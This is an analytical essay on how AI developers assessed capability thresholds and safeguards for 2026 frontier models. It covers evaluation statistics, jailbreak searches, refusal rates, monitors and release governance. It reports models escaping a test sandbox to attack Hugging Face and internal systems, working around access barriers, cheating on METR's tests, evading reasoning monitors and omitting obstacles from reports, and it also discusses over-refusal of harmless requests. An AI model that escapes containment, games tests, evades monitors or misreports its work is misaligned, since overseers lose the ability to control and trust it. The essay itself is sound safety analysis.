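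Whether this uncertainty affects the verdict depends on the cut-off, which OpenAI doesn't state in its discussion of the result. If the cut-off is 80%, Astra fell one bug short. If it is 90%, Astra fell five short, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. OpenAI's later appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna confusingly describes the same Astra result as below the *Critical* threshold. Both descriptions may be true, but they are very different claims, and the second doesn't show how close Astra came to High.

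It is also unclear what a good cut-off would be. In biology, OpenAI could compare models with experts who took the same test. On the debugging test, the human score is automatically 100%, because the set contains only bugs that somebody at OpenAI eventually fixed. The useful comparison would be with a mid-career engineer who had never seen the experiments and had about a day for each bug. Such an engineer might fix fewer than 32. Without that comparison, it is hard to see why 78% falls short of a "highly performant" assistant. There may be good reasons, such as weakness in planning experiments or working with colleagues, but a debugging score doesn't measure those skills.

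In its next verdict, in November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in self-improvement, though GPT-6.2 Sol had not. Mowshowitz gave the company credit "for admitting this rather than dodging" and said the result was to be expected. The November verdict suggests that the September model was close to the line, where a few bugs more or less could change the outcome. It doesn't show that the September verdict was wrong, since the November model was newer and better.

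### No successes in seven attempts

The security company Irregular gave Astra seven challenges from Elite, the hardest level of its test of attacks on real software and hardware. Astra solved none of them. OpenAI also reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate compatible with *n* straight failures at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For seven failures, that is about 35%.

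| Failures in a row, with no success | Highest true success rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A success rate of 35% is very high to leave open for a capability threshold that concerns attacks on "many" hardened systems. A model that could break three such systems in ten would arguably meet the threshold, yet it would fail all seven challenges about 8% of the time. Irregular's July test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved none of nine Elite challenges, left open a rate of up to 28%. Even a 5% rate may be enough for an attacker who can choose among hundreds of targets. Ruling out a 5% rate takes 59 failures with no successes, and tests this difficult are expensive to build.

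The calculation treats the seven Elite challenges as a random sample of the world's hardened systems, which they aren't. If they all require the same unusual skill, failing all seven is little more informative than failing one. If Irregular let Astra try each challenge many times, the result is stronger evidence about those seven targets than the formula implies, but no stronger about other systems.

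OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break into a browser and the core of an operating system, and OpenAI rated the model Critical. A committee that saw only the Elite result could have made a plausible case for ruling out that rating. The successes carry more weight than the failures because a working exploit shows that the model has the capability, even though it left seven challenges unsolved.

Scores can also change for reasons that confidence intervals don't cover. In July, Irregular reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges in the whole test (10%). In the comparison with Astra two months later, the same model had solved 34 of 226 (15%). On SecureBio's test of rebuilding biological AI tools, Sol's reported score fell from 85% in July (for the helpful-only version) to 69% in September. The testers may have changed the tasks, the equipment, the number of attempts or, in SecureBio's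 case, the version of the model. A developer that compares a single run with a fixed cut-off ignores this variation, even though the 16-point drop is larger than the gap between Astra's raw score and the cut-off in two of the four High biology tests.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic ran into a different problem with its tests of AI research ability, which became too easy. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated ones. The threshold then in force concerned the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. High scores on the tests can't rule out that a model has this ability, but they don't show that it does, because the real job is harder than the short, well-defined tasks in the tests.

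Anthropic therefore ruled this out mainly by surveying its own staff on whether the model could replace such a researcher. It admitted that this judgment was more subjective than it would like.

A survey like this is useful evidence because staff who have used a model on real work for a few weeks know whether it loses track of a project, misreads results or needs frequent help. A benchmark with a clear goal and an automatic grader doesn't measure these problems. The survey also avoids most of the problems with proxies because its question is about the job itself. OpenAI defines High self-improvement by the effect on its researchers, so their experience would be more direct evidence for that threshold than the 41 bugs.

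These surveys have serious weaknesses, though. The respondents work for the company that wants to release the model, and many probably own part of it. They use similar tools and talk to each other, so their answers aren't independent and the table above doesn't apply to them. A researcher who has never tried to hand a whole project to the model can't report that it would have managed it, which is the elicitation problem again. Two people with the same opinion of the model could also answer differently because they interpret the question differently. "Could this model replace a junior colleague?" may mean today, with current software and no supervision, or in three months, with better software and a weekly meeting.

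A company could fix some of this by asking about particular projects instead of a job title, keeping the answers anonymous, publishing the questions and the full range of replies, and checking a sample of the claims against records of what the model did. An outside body could run the survey. The verdict would still depend on judgement, but readers could see how much disagreement lay behind it.

OpenAI's evidence on the most severe level of self-improvement has also depended on judgement. The evaluator METR ran its time-horizon test on GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated unusually often, by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. The estimate depended so heavily on how METR counted the cheating that METR did not consider it robust. According to OpenAI, METR then looked at other test results and at incident reports from OpenAI, and judged that Sol would not enable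 fully automated AI research. That conclusion is very plausible for a model of July 2026, but METR reached it after the planned measurement had failed, and relied partly on material that OpenAI supplied.

### Acting without a verdict

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability can add protections without first proving that the model has it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons. It had not established that the model had done so. Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology.

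That August, OpenAI classified the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to be cautious. OpenAI took the same precaution with Astra's hacking ability in August 2026, before reaching a firm verdict.

The main argument for precautionary classification is that the best evidence on whether a model helps novices comes from laboratory trials, which are slow. If a company waited for a trial before adding safeguards, its safeguards would always lag behind its newest models. The two possible mistakes also do very unequal harm, so being unable to rule out that a model is over the threshold is enough reason to add safeguards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is over the threshold, and that releasing it unprotected in that case would do 100 times as much harm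 as unnecessary safeguards would. The expected harm of releasing it without safeguards is then about ten times that of adding them, even though the model is probably harmless.

The safeguards also burden legitimate users. In SecureBio's test, Astra with its safeguards on answered 95.3% of harmless biology requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it refused nearly five times as many. OpenAI's programme for vetted biology organisations reduces this problem, but a student or a small laboratory may not qualify.

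Critics can fairly object that precaution lets a company avoid ever making a definite finding. OpenAI was still using the formula in September 2026, more than a year after ChatGPT agent, when it wrote that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High". The models' biological knowledge improved considerably over that year. One of them may well have crossed the threshold, but the label would have been the same before and after. Governments and DNA suppliers might prepare differently for a probable danger than for a remote one, and they can't tell from the label which they are facing. No later evidence can refute the statement "We are treating this model as High", so nobody can hold the company to it as a prediction.

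The objection shows that a precautionary label can support a release decision without establishing whether the model has crossed the threshold. It doesn't show that the safeguards were a mistake. The missing finding also matters for the next stage of the assessment, because how strong the safeguards need to be depends on how dangerous the model is. A company could fill most of this gap with little effort by publishing its estimate of the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the study that would settle the question, and a date for that study.

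OpenAI has also been inconsistent about where it takes precautions. It treated Astra as High in biology because it could not show that the model was below that level, but as below High in self-improvement because the model had not reached the cut-off, even though a test of 41 tasks has a large margin of error. Treating Astra as High in self-improvement too would have required few new safeguards. The framework requires only High-standard security controls for that level, and Astra already needed those because of its biology and cybersecurity ratings.

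## How safeguards are judged sufficient once a threshold is crossed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after declaring it Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was too weak to help attackers, so it had to show that they would rarely get help from it and that Astra would not attack anything on its own initiative.

OpenAI names two dangers, misuse and misalignment. Misuse means that a malicious user gets Astra to write exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to run a whole attack. Misalignment means that Astra causes the damage itself by doing something nobody authorised. To plan for misuse, OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international finance that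 costs billions. It considered both small and well-funded groups, and attackers who split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts.

In biology, OpenAI assumes that a novice attacker needs repeated, tailored help with many steps. It therefore worries less about a single bad answer than about many of them over time, and it designed its safeguards to make repeated help hard to get. The assumption that an attacker needs repeated help is reasonable for a novice copying a known pathogen, but less so for an expert who has a laboratory and lacks only one good idea.

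### The layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls the general approach "defense in depth", meaning that several safeguards stand between a user and serious harm. The first is training the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter setting for accounts it considers higher-risk, where the model refuses most cyber requests that could serve either attack or defence.

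Classifiers screen for harmful content that the model fails to refuse. Some monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it. A fast filter also scans every conversation for biology and cybersecurity content, and a slower AI model then checks the selected answers against OpenAI's list of threats. In July, according to OpenAI, this screening caught 94.8% of the risky biology cases and 80.6% of the risky cyber cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples.

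Refusals and misuse filters do little about misalignment, because there may be no harmful request to catch. OpenAI relies mainly on training Astra to respect limits. In one test of office tasks, Astra looked for a way around barriers such as "access denied" errors in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The stakes were mostly low and the outer controls were off, but the 19% rate means OpenAI can't depend on training alone. It added a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions as it works and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some requests from other companies' software, the monitor can send an alert but can't automatically stop the work. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

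OpenAI also tracks what each account does over time. It may respond to a suspicious pattern with closer monitoring, the stricter refusal setting, reduced access or a ban. Companies that build products on Astra can label requests by end user so OpenAI can act against one person. Without those labels, it's harder to tell an attacker from the product's ordinary customers.

Vetted access lets OpenAI keep the general rules strict while still serving defenders. Astra normally completes 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations that a flaw is dangerous), but it completes 92% for users of Daybreak Blue, the vetted programme for security work. Somebody who steals a Daybreak Blue account therefore hardly needs a jailbreak to get such exploits. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model, requires extra login security from individual members, and keeps monitoring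 them.

These safeguards depend on the security of the weights, since a thief with a copy could train the refusals away and use the model without classifiers or bans. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra, restricts who can reach them and limits what can leave its networks. The system card describes these controls but reports no scores for them.

A second layer of safeguards adds less protection if it fails on the same requests as the first. Suppose a model lets through 8.5% of attacks and a classifier misses 19.4%. (These figures are Astra's refusal result and the July cyber result, which come from different tests, so the calculation is only an illustration.) If the two fail independently, 1.6% of attacks get past both, but this rises to 8.5% if every attack that gets past the model also gets past the classifier. A harmful request presented as a defensive exercise might well get past both.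 OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely.

Testing only the complete system can also miss a layer that isn't working. In autumn 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the outer classifiers disabled and found that it rarely refused to help evade the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, although the versions with full safeguards refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test, even without the classifiers.

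### What the refusal rates measure

Shortly before the release, OpenAI announced that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since published several other rates that sound similar but measure different things.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | System under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | 59.0% | 91.5% | Model alone |
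| Severe biology jailbreak prompts refused | 10.3% | 98.2% | Model alone |
| Severe biology requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% | Model alone |
| Harmful biology requests refused (SecureBio) | 66.2% | 82.9% | Model with safeguards |

Oddly, Astra's lowest biology score is for the configuration with the most protection, most likely because the testers asked different questions and used different standards for what a model should refuse. OpenAI marks answers against its own policies, while SecureBio chose which requests a model ought to refuse. The share of those requests that got past the safeguards fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, which is real progress. But SecureBio had noted when testing Sol that a model's answers can vary a lot in how dangerous they are, so the 17.1% figure doesn't measure how many would help somebody build a weapon.

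The jailbreak comparison favors Astra because OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts that would defeat *past* GPT models. OpenAI says it expected those models to score low. Real attackers will tune their prompts against Astra. Half of the test prompts did come from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which somewhat reduces the risk that Astra had only learned to resist the attackers it trained against. The test leaves out the classifiers and everything after them, so it understates the protection that an ordinary user would encounter.

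### Why a refusal rate is not a risk estimate

Astra is a good deal less safe than 91.5% suggests, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt fails 91.5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting through at least once. The chance first exceeds 50% at the eighth attempt. Astra is still a big improvement on Sol, which refuses 59% of the time and gives an attacker better than even odds after two attempts.

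Real attempts are not independent. Resending a refused prompt may achieve very little, which helps the defender. But a prompt that works once will often work again, and whoever finds it can reuse it or post it online. Attackers also learn from each refusal. In the extreme case, 8.5% of prompts always work and the rest never do. An attacker who sends one random prompt ten times then has an 8.5% chance of success, while one who tries ten different random prompts still has a 59% chance and, if they succeed, has a prompt that works every time.

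Serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. OpenAI argued in July that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the effort required of an attacker would rise exponentially. That is true if a single refusal ruins the whole attempt, but if the attacker can save the work so far and retry only the failed exchange, the effort rises in proportion to the number of exchanges. At Astra's refusal rate, each exchange would take about 12 tries on average, so an attack of thirty exchanges would take about 350 tries, which a script could send in an afternoon.

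Astra would refuse some 320 of those requests, though, and each refusal gives OpenAI a chance to notice the account. If OpenAI banned every account after three attempts, an attacker with one account would have a 23% chance of getting at least one request through. With four accounts, the chance would rise to 66%. The protection therefore depends on how fast OpenAI reacts and how hard it is to open another account, and the system card has no figure for either. OpenAI says only that enforcement thresholds vary between products and will change, and acknowledges that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" that may affect legitimate defenders.

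Some of OpenAI's tests do account for persistent attackers. In one, an automated attacker adapts over a conversation, and the model passes only if it resists every attack in a series. In another, the security company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. Its estimate of the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% with Sol to 8.5% with Astra (unrelated to the 8.5% above). Such results are much more useful than a plain refusal rate, although hijacking someone else's agent is a different problem from misusing one's own.

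### The search for jailbreaks

OpenAI worries most about *universal jailbreaks*, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. It used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for ones that defeat GPT-5.6's safeguards. A single Nvidia A100 chip or its equivalent would have needed about 80 years to do this. For Astra, OpenAI estimates 200,000 hours, but this covers only one portion of the work and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, so the two figures can't show which model OpenAI tested harder. Both figures also measure effort, and a long search that finds little is reassuring only if real attackers would try similar attacks. OpenAI's attackers did have an advantage over real ones, because they could see Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules.

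The July search also measured how much harmful work an attacker can get done past all the blocking, which is closer to the real danger than a refusal rate. With blocking turned off, the best universal jailbreak left Sol's hacking ability almost intact. Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI added fixes. These results cover only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about.

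For Astra, OpenAI brought in four private red-teaming firms, which attack a system on its owner's behalf. The firms could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. A jailbreak counted as severe if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI forbids and left the model able to do the work, which in cybersecurity meant solving problems from ExploitBench. None of the firms found a severe jailbreak. This is good evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find in the time the firms had, but weak evidence that none exist. OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI then took steps to block them. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

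The UK's AISI had more success in July. Its testers found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round, often within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its hacking skills. They too could see more than a real attacker would, including the reasoning of the model that judges suspicious answers. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The safeguards section of the Astra card describes no equivalent test by AISI, so it is unclear whether AISI would have failed as the private firms did. AISI later tested Astra on a simulated company network, but with the cyber safeguards off, so that test doesn't answer the question.

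### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though AISI expected to find more jailbreaks, so OpenAI's standard can't require that no jailbreaks exist. In practice, it seems to require that finding and using one takes enough time and effort, and carries enough risk of detection, to make severe harm unlikely.

The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves OpenAI a lot of room to decide what is sufficient. For Astra, OpenAI made this a little more specific by requiring the safeguards to "robustly prevent" attackers from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and to "rapidly detect and contain" seriously harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI still sets no numerical limit on the residual risk, and it doesn't say what score, in place of 91.5% or 82.9%, would have stopped the release. Its fuller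 reasoning is in an unpublished internal Safeguards Report.

A numerical limit would need at least a guess at the number of attackers, which no test of safeguards can reveal. Suppose that 100 capable groups a year try to cause a catastrophe with a model, and each has a 1% chance of getting past every safeguard and succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 63% a year. To bring it down to 1%, each group's chance would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. If there were only one such group, the original safeguards would already keep the risk at 1%.

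The best defence of OpenAI's vague wording is that nobody knows how many groups would try, and a company held to a precise limit might adjust its guess until the total fell within the limit. But OpenAI could publish its guess as a range and name in advance a result that would make it restrict the model, such as a universal jailbreak that it can't fix within a week. Both would be rough, but they would give critics something specific to dispute.

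Anthropic's rules put more weight on particular protections. A model past its threshold for known weapons must have the ASL-3 protections or better, so people can at least ask whether each one is in place. Anthropic's 2023 policy also came closer to setting a pass mark by including a test by expert attackers. Given what AISI found, GPT-5.6 Sol might have struggled to pass a hacking version of that test. However, AISI judged its jailbreaks on public benchmarks, and Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold to which such a test would apply. A test like this is clear, but the result depends on how good the experts are and how long they have.

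Google DeepMind requires a safety case and weighs the remaining risk against what other public models can already do. This comparison makes sense for a single release, because an attacker gains little from a second source of the same help. But risk could gradually increase across the industry if each company justifies its release by pointing to models that others have already released.

### Safety cases

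To make a safety case, a developer starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into narrower claims, and supplies evidence for each. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* proposed them for AI as a tool for both companies and regulators. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to the particular setting in which a system is used, so an argument for releasing a model to vetted defenders would not cover releasing it to everyone.

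For Astra, the main claim about misuse might be that attackers will not get working exploits for hardened systems out of the model. It would rest on at least five others:

- Astra refuses most such requests.
- Classifiers stop most of the harmful answers that remain.
- OpenAI bans persistent attackers before they have collected enough pieces.
- Attackers can't take over vetted accounts.
- Nobody steals the weights.

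OpenAI has published test scores for the first two claims, but for the other three it has mostly described what it does. Separating the claims reveals an obvious gap in the argument at account enforcement, which has to deal with someone who tries 350 times. That gap is easy to overlook in a long list of safeguards.

OpenAI has begun to move towards safety cases, though for training rather than release. On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra came out, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they probably could not yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

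According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a safety case under OpenAI's training guidelines covers the model's alignment training, the isolation of the systems it runs in, and live monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team must reply. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, and a discovery that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

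The people who write safety cases usually want the project to go ahead, and the dissent report is a sensible way to address that weakness. Both it and the rule about discoveries that invalidate the argument would suit a release decision just as well. OpenAI controls who can use the model during training, but after release, strangers look for jailbreaks every day. Each time they find one, OpenAI has to decide whether fixing it is enough or whether its case for release no longer holds.

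## Who decides, and how the decision on GPT-6 Astra was made

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release a model and accepts whatever risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, which only advises, receives the Capabilities Report and, for a model past a threshold, the Safeguards Report. It can also ask independent experts to assess the evidence. It may then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose alternatives, such as different conditions of release. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

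The group has little independence. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, and the framework states that members cannot "filibuster". OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. Staff would therefore probably be able to find out if the chief executive overruled the group.

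The board can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the framework doesn't require the committee to approve a release beforehand. A reversal after launch can still help, because OpenAI runs its main models on computers it controls and can switch them off, though it can't take back an exploit that somebody has already obtained from a model.

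OpenAI's legal companion to the framework also commits the company to writing down why it considers a model's risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For Astra, one such condition might be a jailbreak that OpenAI can't fix. The document doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing these conditions.

### The deciding bodies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

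Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to see that the company follows the policy. They judged whether a model had crossed a threshold and settled questions about its release. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. They didn't need the consent of either. Changes to the policy itself needed the board's approval, after consultation with the trust.

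Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allows general release of a model past a critical level only after an appropriate corporate body has found the safety case adequate. The framework lists three internal councils as examples, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, but does not specify which one decides in a given case.

On paper, Google DeepMind's arrangement is stricter than OpenAI's, since a committee must agree before release, while OpenAI's leadership can act without its advisory group. How much stricter it is in practice depends on who sits on the committee. If its members answer to the executives who want the launch, their veto may be no more effective than advice. Anthropic's trust is the only one of these bodies designed to have no financial stake in the outcome, but under the 2024 policy it learned of a release decision only after the two executives had made it.

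### GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026 and released it on 9 July. Both times, OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical in cybersecurity because it had not completed an attack on hardened software by itself. OpenAI conceded that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

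That same month, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also got into four other services, which OpenAI had not named. The models were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, but they got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

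Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, identifies the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that played a key role and that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 21 July, the company put its review under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. The security firm CrowdStrike had been helping to check OpenAI's account since early in the response, and by 29 July METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, were assessing how the models had behaved. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August.

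The incident may bear on Sol's rating. A model can qualify as Critical by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal, and these models attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. On 7 August OpenAI repeated that Sol was High rather than Critical, without discussing whether the incident affected that rating. The rating may well be right. The unreleased model may have done the hardest parts, and Hugging Face's systems may not have been hardened in the sense OpenAI intends. But since the judgement is based on "the totality of available evidence", OpenAI ought to address the attack publicly.

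The advisory group mainly reviews models before release, using evidence from tests, some of which have to run with safeguards off. The most dangerous moment can therefore come before the group has a report to read. OpenAI's framework allows for assessing an unfinished model if forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk during development, but that only helps if the forecasts are accurate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

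### August: work stops, but not all of it

OpenAI's first conclusion about Astra was that it could not rule out that the model was Critical. It reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, and announced it the next day. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber concerns.

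OpenAI paused work twice that summer, though accounts often merge the two pauses. The first time, in response to the Hugging Face incident, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it hardened its research systems. The second time, because of the doubts about Astra, it stopped any internal Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. An OpenAI spokesperson drew roughly this distinction when explaining the late release, saying that everything had paused after Hugging Face and that the company "then took extra time" to make sure the launch was safe.

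By 18 August some Astra training and testing had resumed under the new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that a significant number of jobs were still waiting, and that safety and alignment work had priority in the move to the more secure environments. The company's largest planned training run was also still on hold, and restarted on 28 August.

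OpenAI may not have followed its own rule, which is to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified a Critical standard. It never stopped all work on Astra, and it restarted the large run for future versions of the model four days before it formally declared Astra Critical.

A generous reader would reply that OpenAI worked out the missing standard during August and let each job resume once it met that standard. This was sensible for safety, since people have to run a model to test and align it. A strict reader would object that the framework's wording is "halt", with no exception for work moved somewhere safer, and that OpenAI published its new requirements in blog posts instead of the framework. It is also hard to argue that the halt could not apply before 1 September, because in the legal companion OpenAI cites its practice of treating a model as past a threshold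 when it can't rule that out. OpenAI's conduct was probably better than following the rule to the letter would have been. Still, the company decided what the rule meant while applying it, and it could do the same next time with a worse result.

### The evidence for Critical

The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack two hardened targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts monitored safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the software's source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

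Astra produced a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours. Two months earlier, in July, GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to produce a working exploit of critical severity, even though OpenAI's staff redirected its efforts.

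The security company Irregular got more mixed results, which OpenAI published in the system card.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware, all challenges solved | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| Elite challenges among these | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average success rate in those scenarios | 27% | 59% |

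Astra solved two and a half times as many of the main challenges as Sol, and Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much. Some successes used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, and at least one of those flaws was severe. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI saw Astra break hardened software, while Irregular saw it fail on every fully hardened target. The resources may have differed. Irregular cut its tests off from the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra the web, dozens of helpers and, for the browser, 41 hours in all. The two may also define "hardened" differently, since Irregular's successes included browsers too. If money and time explain the different results, only a rich attacker would have Critical ability. If the definition explains them, Irregular might have rated the same model High.

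OpenAI also doesn't say which of its two conditions for Critical the model met. Its public description, about finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", follows the first condition. The published evidence for "many" is thin, though, and consists mainly of two targets in the expert tests and two unknown flaws that Astra used in a benchmark. The second condition is a novel attack on a hardened target, and the browser test fits it quite well if a newly discovered flaw makes an attack novel. A strict reader could still object that a person noticed the wrong copy of the browser and sent Astra back to work.

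OpenAI was still right to call the model Critical. An attacker who can break into a popular browser doesn't need to beat the Elite challenges, and a model that broke both of the hard targets OpenAI described can probably break others. OpenAI had spent August building the safeguards that a Critical model would need, so the formal label on 1 September required little further work. The decision on 6 August was harder, because OpenAI had less evidence then and more to lose.

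### From verdict to release in two days

OpenAI announced the Critical verdict and, in the same post, declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Its internal red team was still carrying out a new wave of attacks at the time. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

Work on the safeguards had begun by 7 August, so the relevant period is about four weeks, and the two days are less alarming than they look. The unfinished red-teaming is more concerning. A company that announces its conclusion before a round of testing ends can still change its mind, but the announcement makes it embarrassing to do so. Later searches did find new jailbreaks, and OpenAI responded with fixes and kept to its plan.

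According to the system card, the advisory group used an internal Safeguards Report in making its recommendation, and leadership used it in deciding that the safeguards were sufficient. That description does not show whether the group was unanimous, what conditions it wanted, or whether leadership accepted all of them.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. The public got a version with strict cyber safeguards, while the most advanced cyber features went to a small group of testers that included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported the company's warning that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

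Hugging Face had met this problem in July while dealing with the attack. Anthropic's models refused to help, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Strict safeguards can therefore harm defenders too, and a developer deciding on a release has to weigh that harm. The staged release is a reasonable answer, though it favours defenders whom OpenAI already knows.

### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High in self-improvement

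OpenAI released Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It was again Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and it was the first model that OpenAI had deployed externally at High for AI self-improvement. Because that claim covers only external deployment, an earlier model could have reached High and stayed inside the company.

This threshold is an odd condition for release, because most of the help that a High model gives OpenAI's researchers comes from using it inside the company. Keeping GPT-6.2 Astra from the public would have done little to limit that help. The classification also changed little about what the framework required, because the model's other ratings already called for the same security controls.

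OpenAI did more than that minimum by increasing its monitoring and its checks on the model's alignment. Mowshowitz calls these steps "not nothing" but doubts they would be enough "if it mattered most". OpenAI's own findings give grounds for this doubt. In some tests, the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A research assistant that hides problems is especially worrying when the research is on its own successors. OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks had weakened, and it adjusted the models' refusals for high-risk requests before release.

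OpenAI still deserves credit for the verdict. It was the first developer to admit publicly that one of its released models had reached this level, and the definition requires so much judgement that it could have found reasons to wait. But OpenAI gave up little by admitting this, so the admission is weak evidence of what it would do near the Critical level, where the framework requires a halt.

### What caution costs, and who pays

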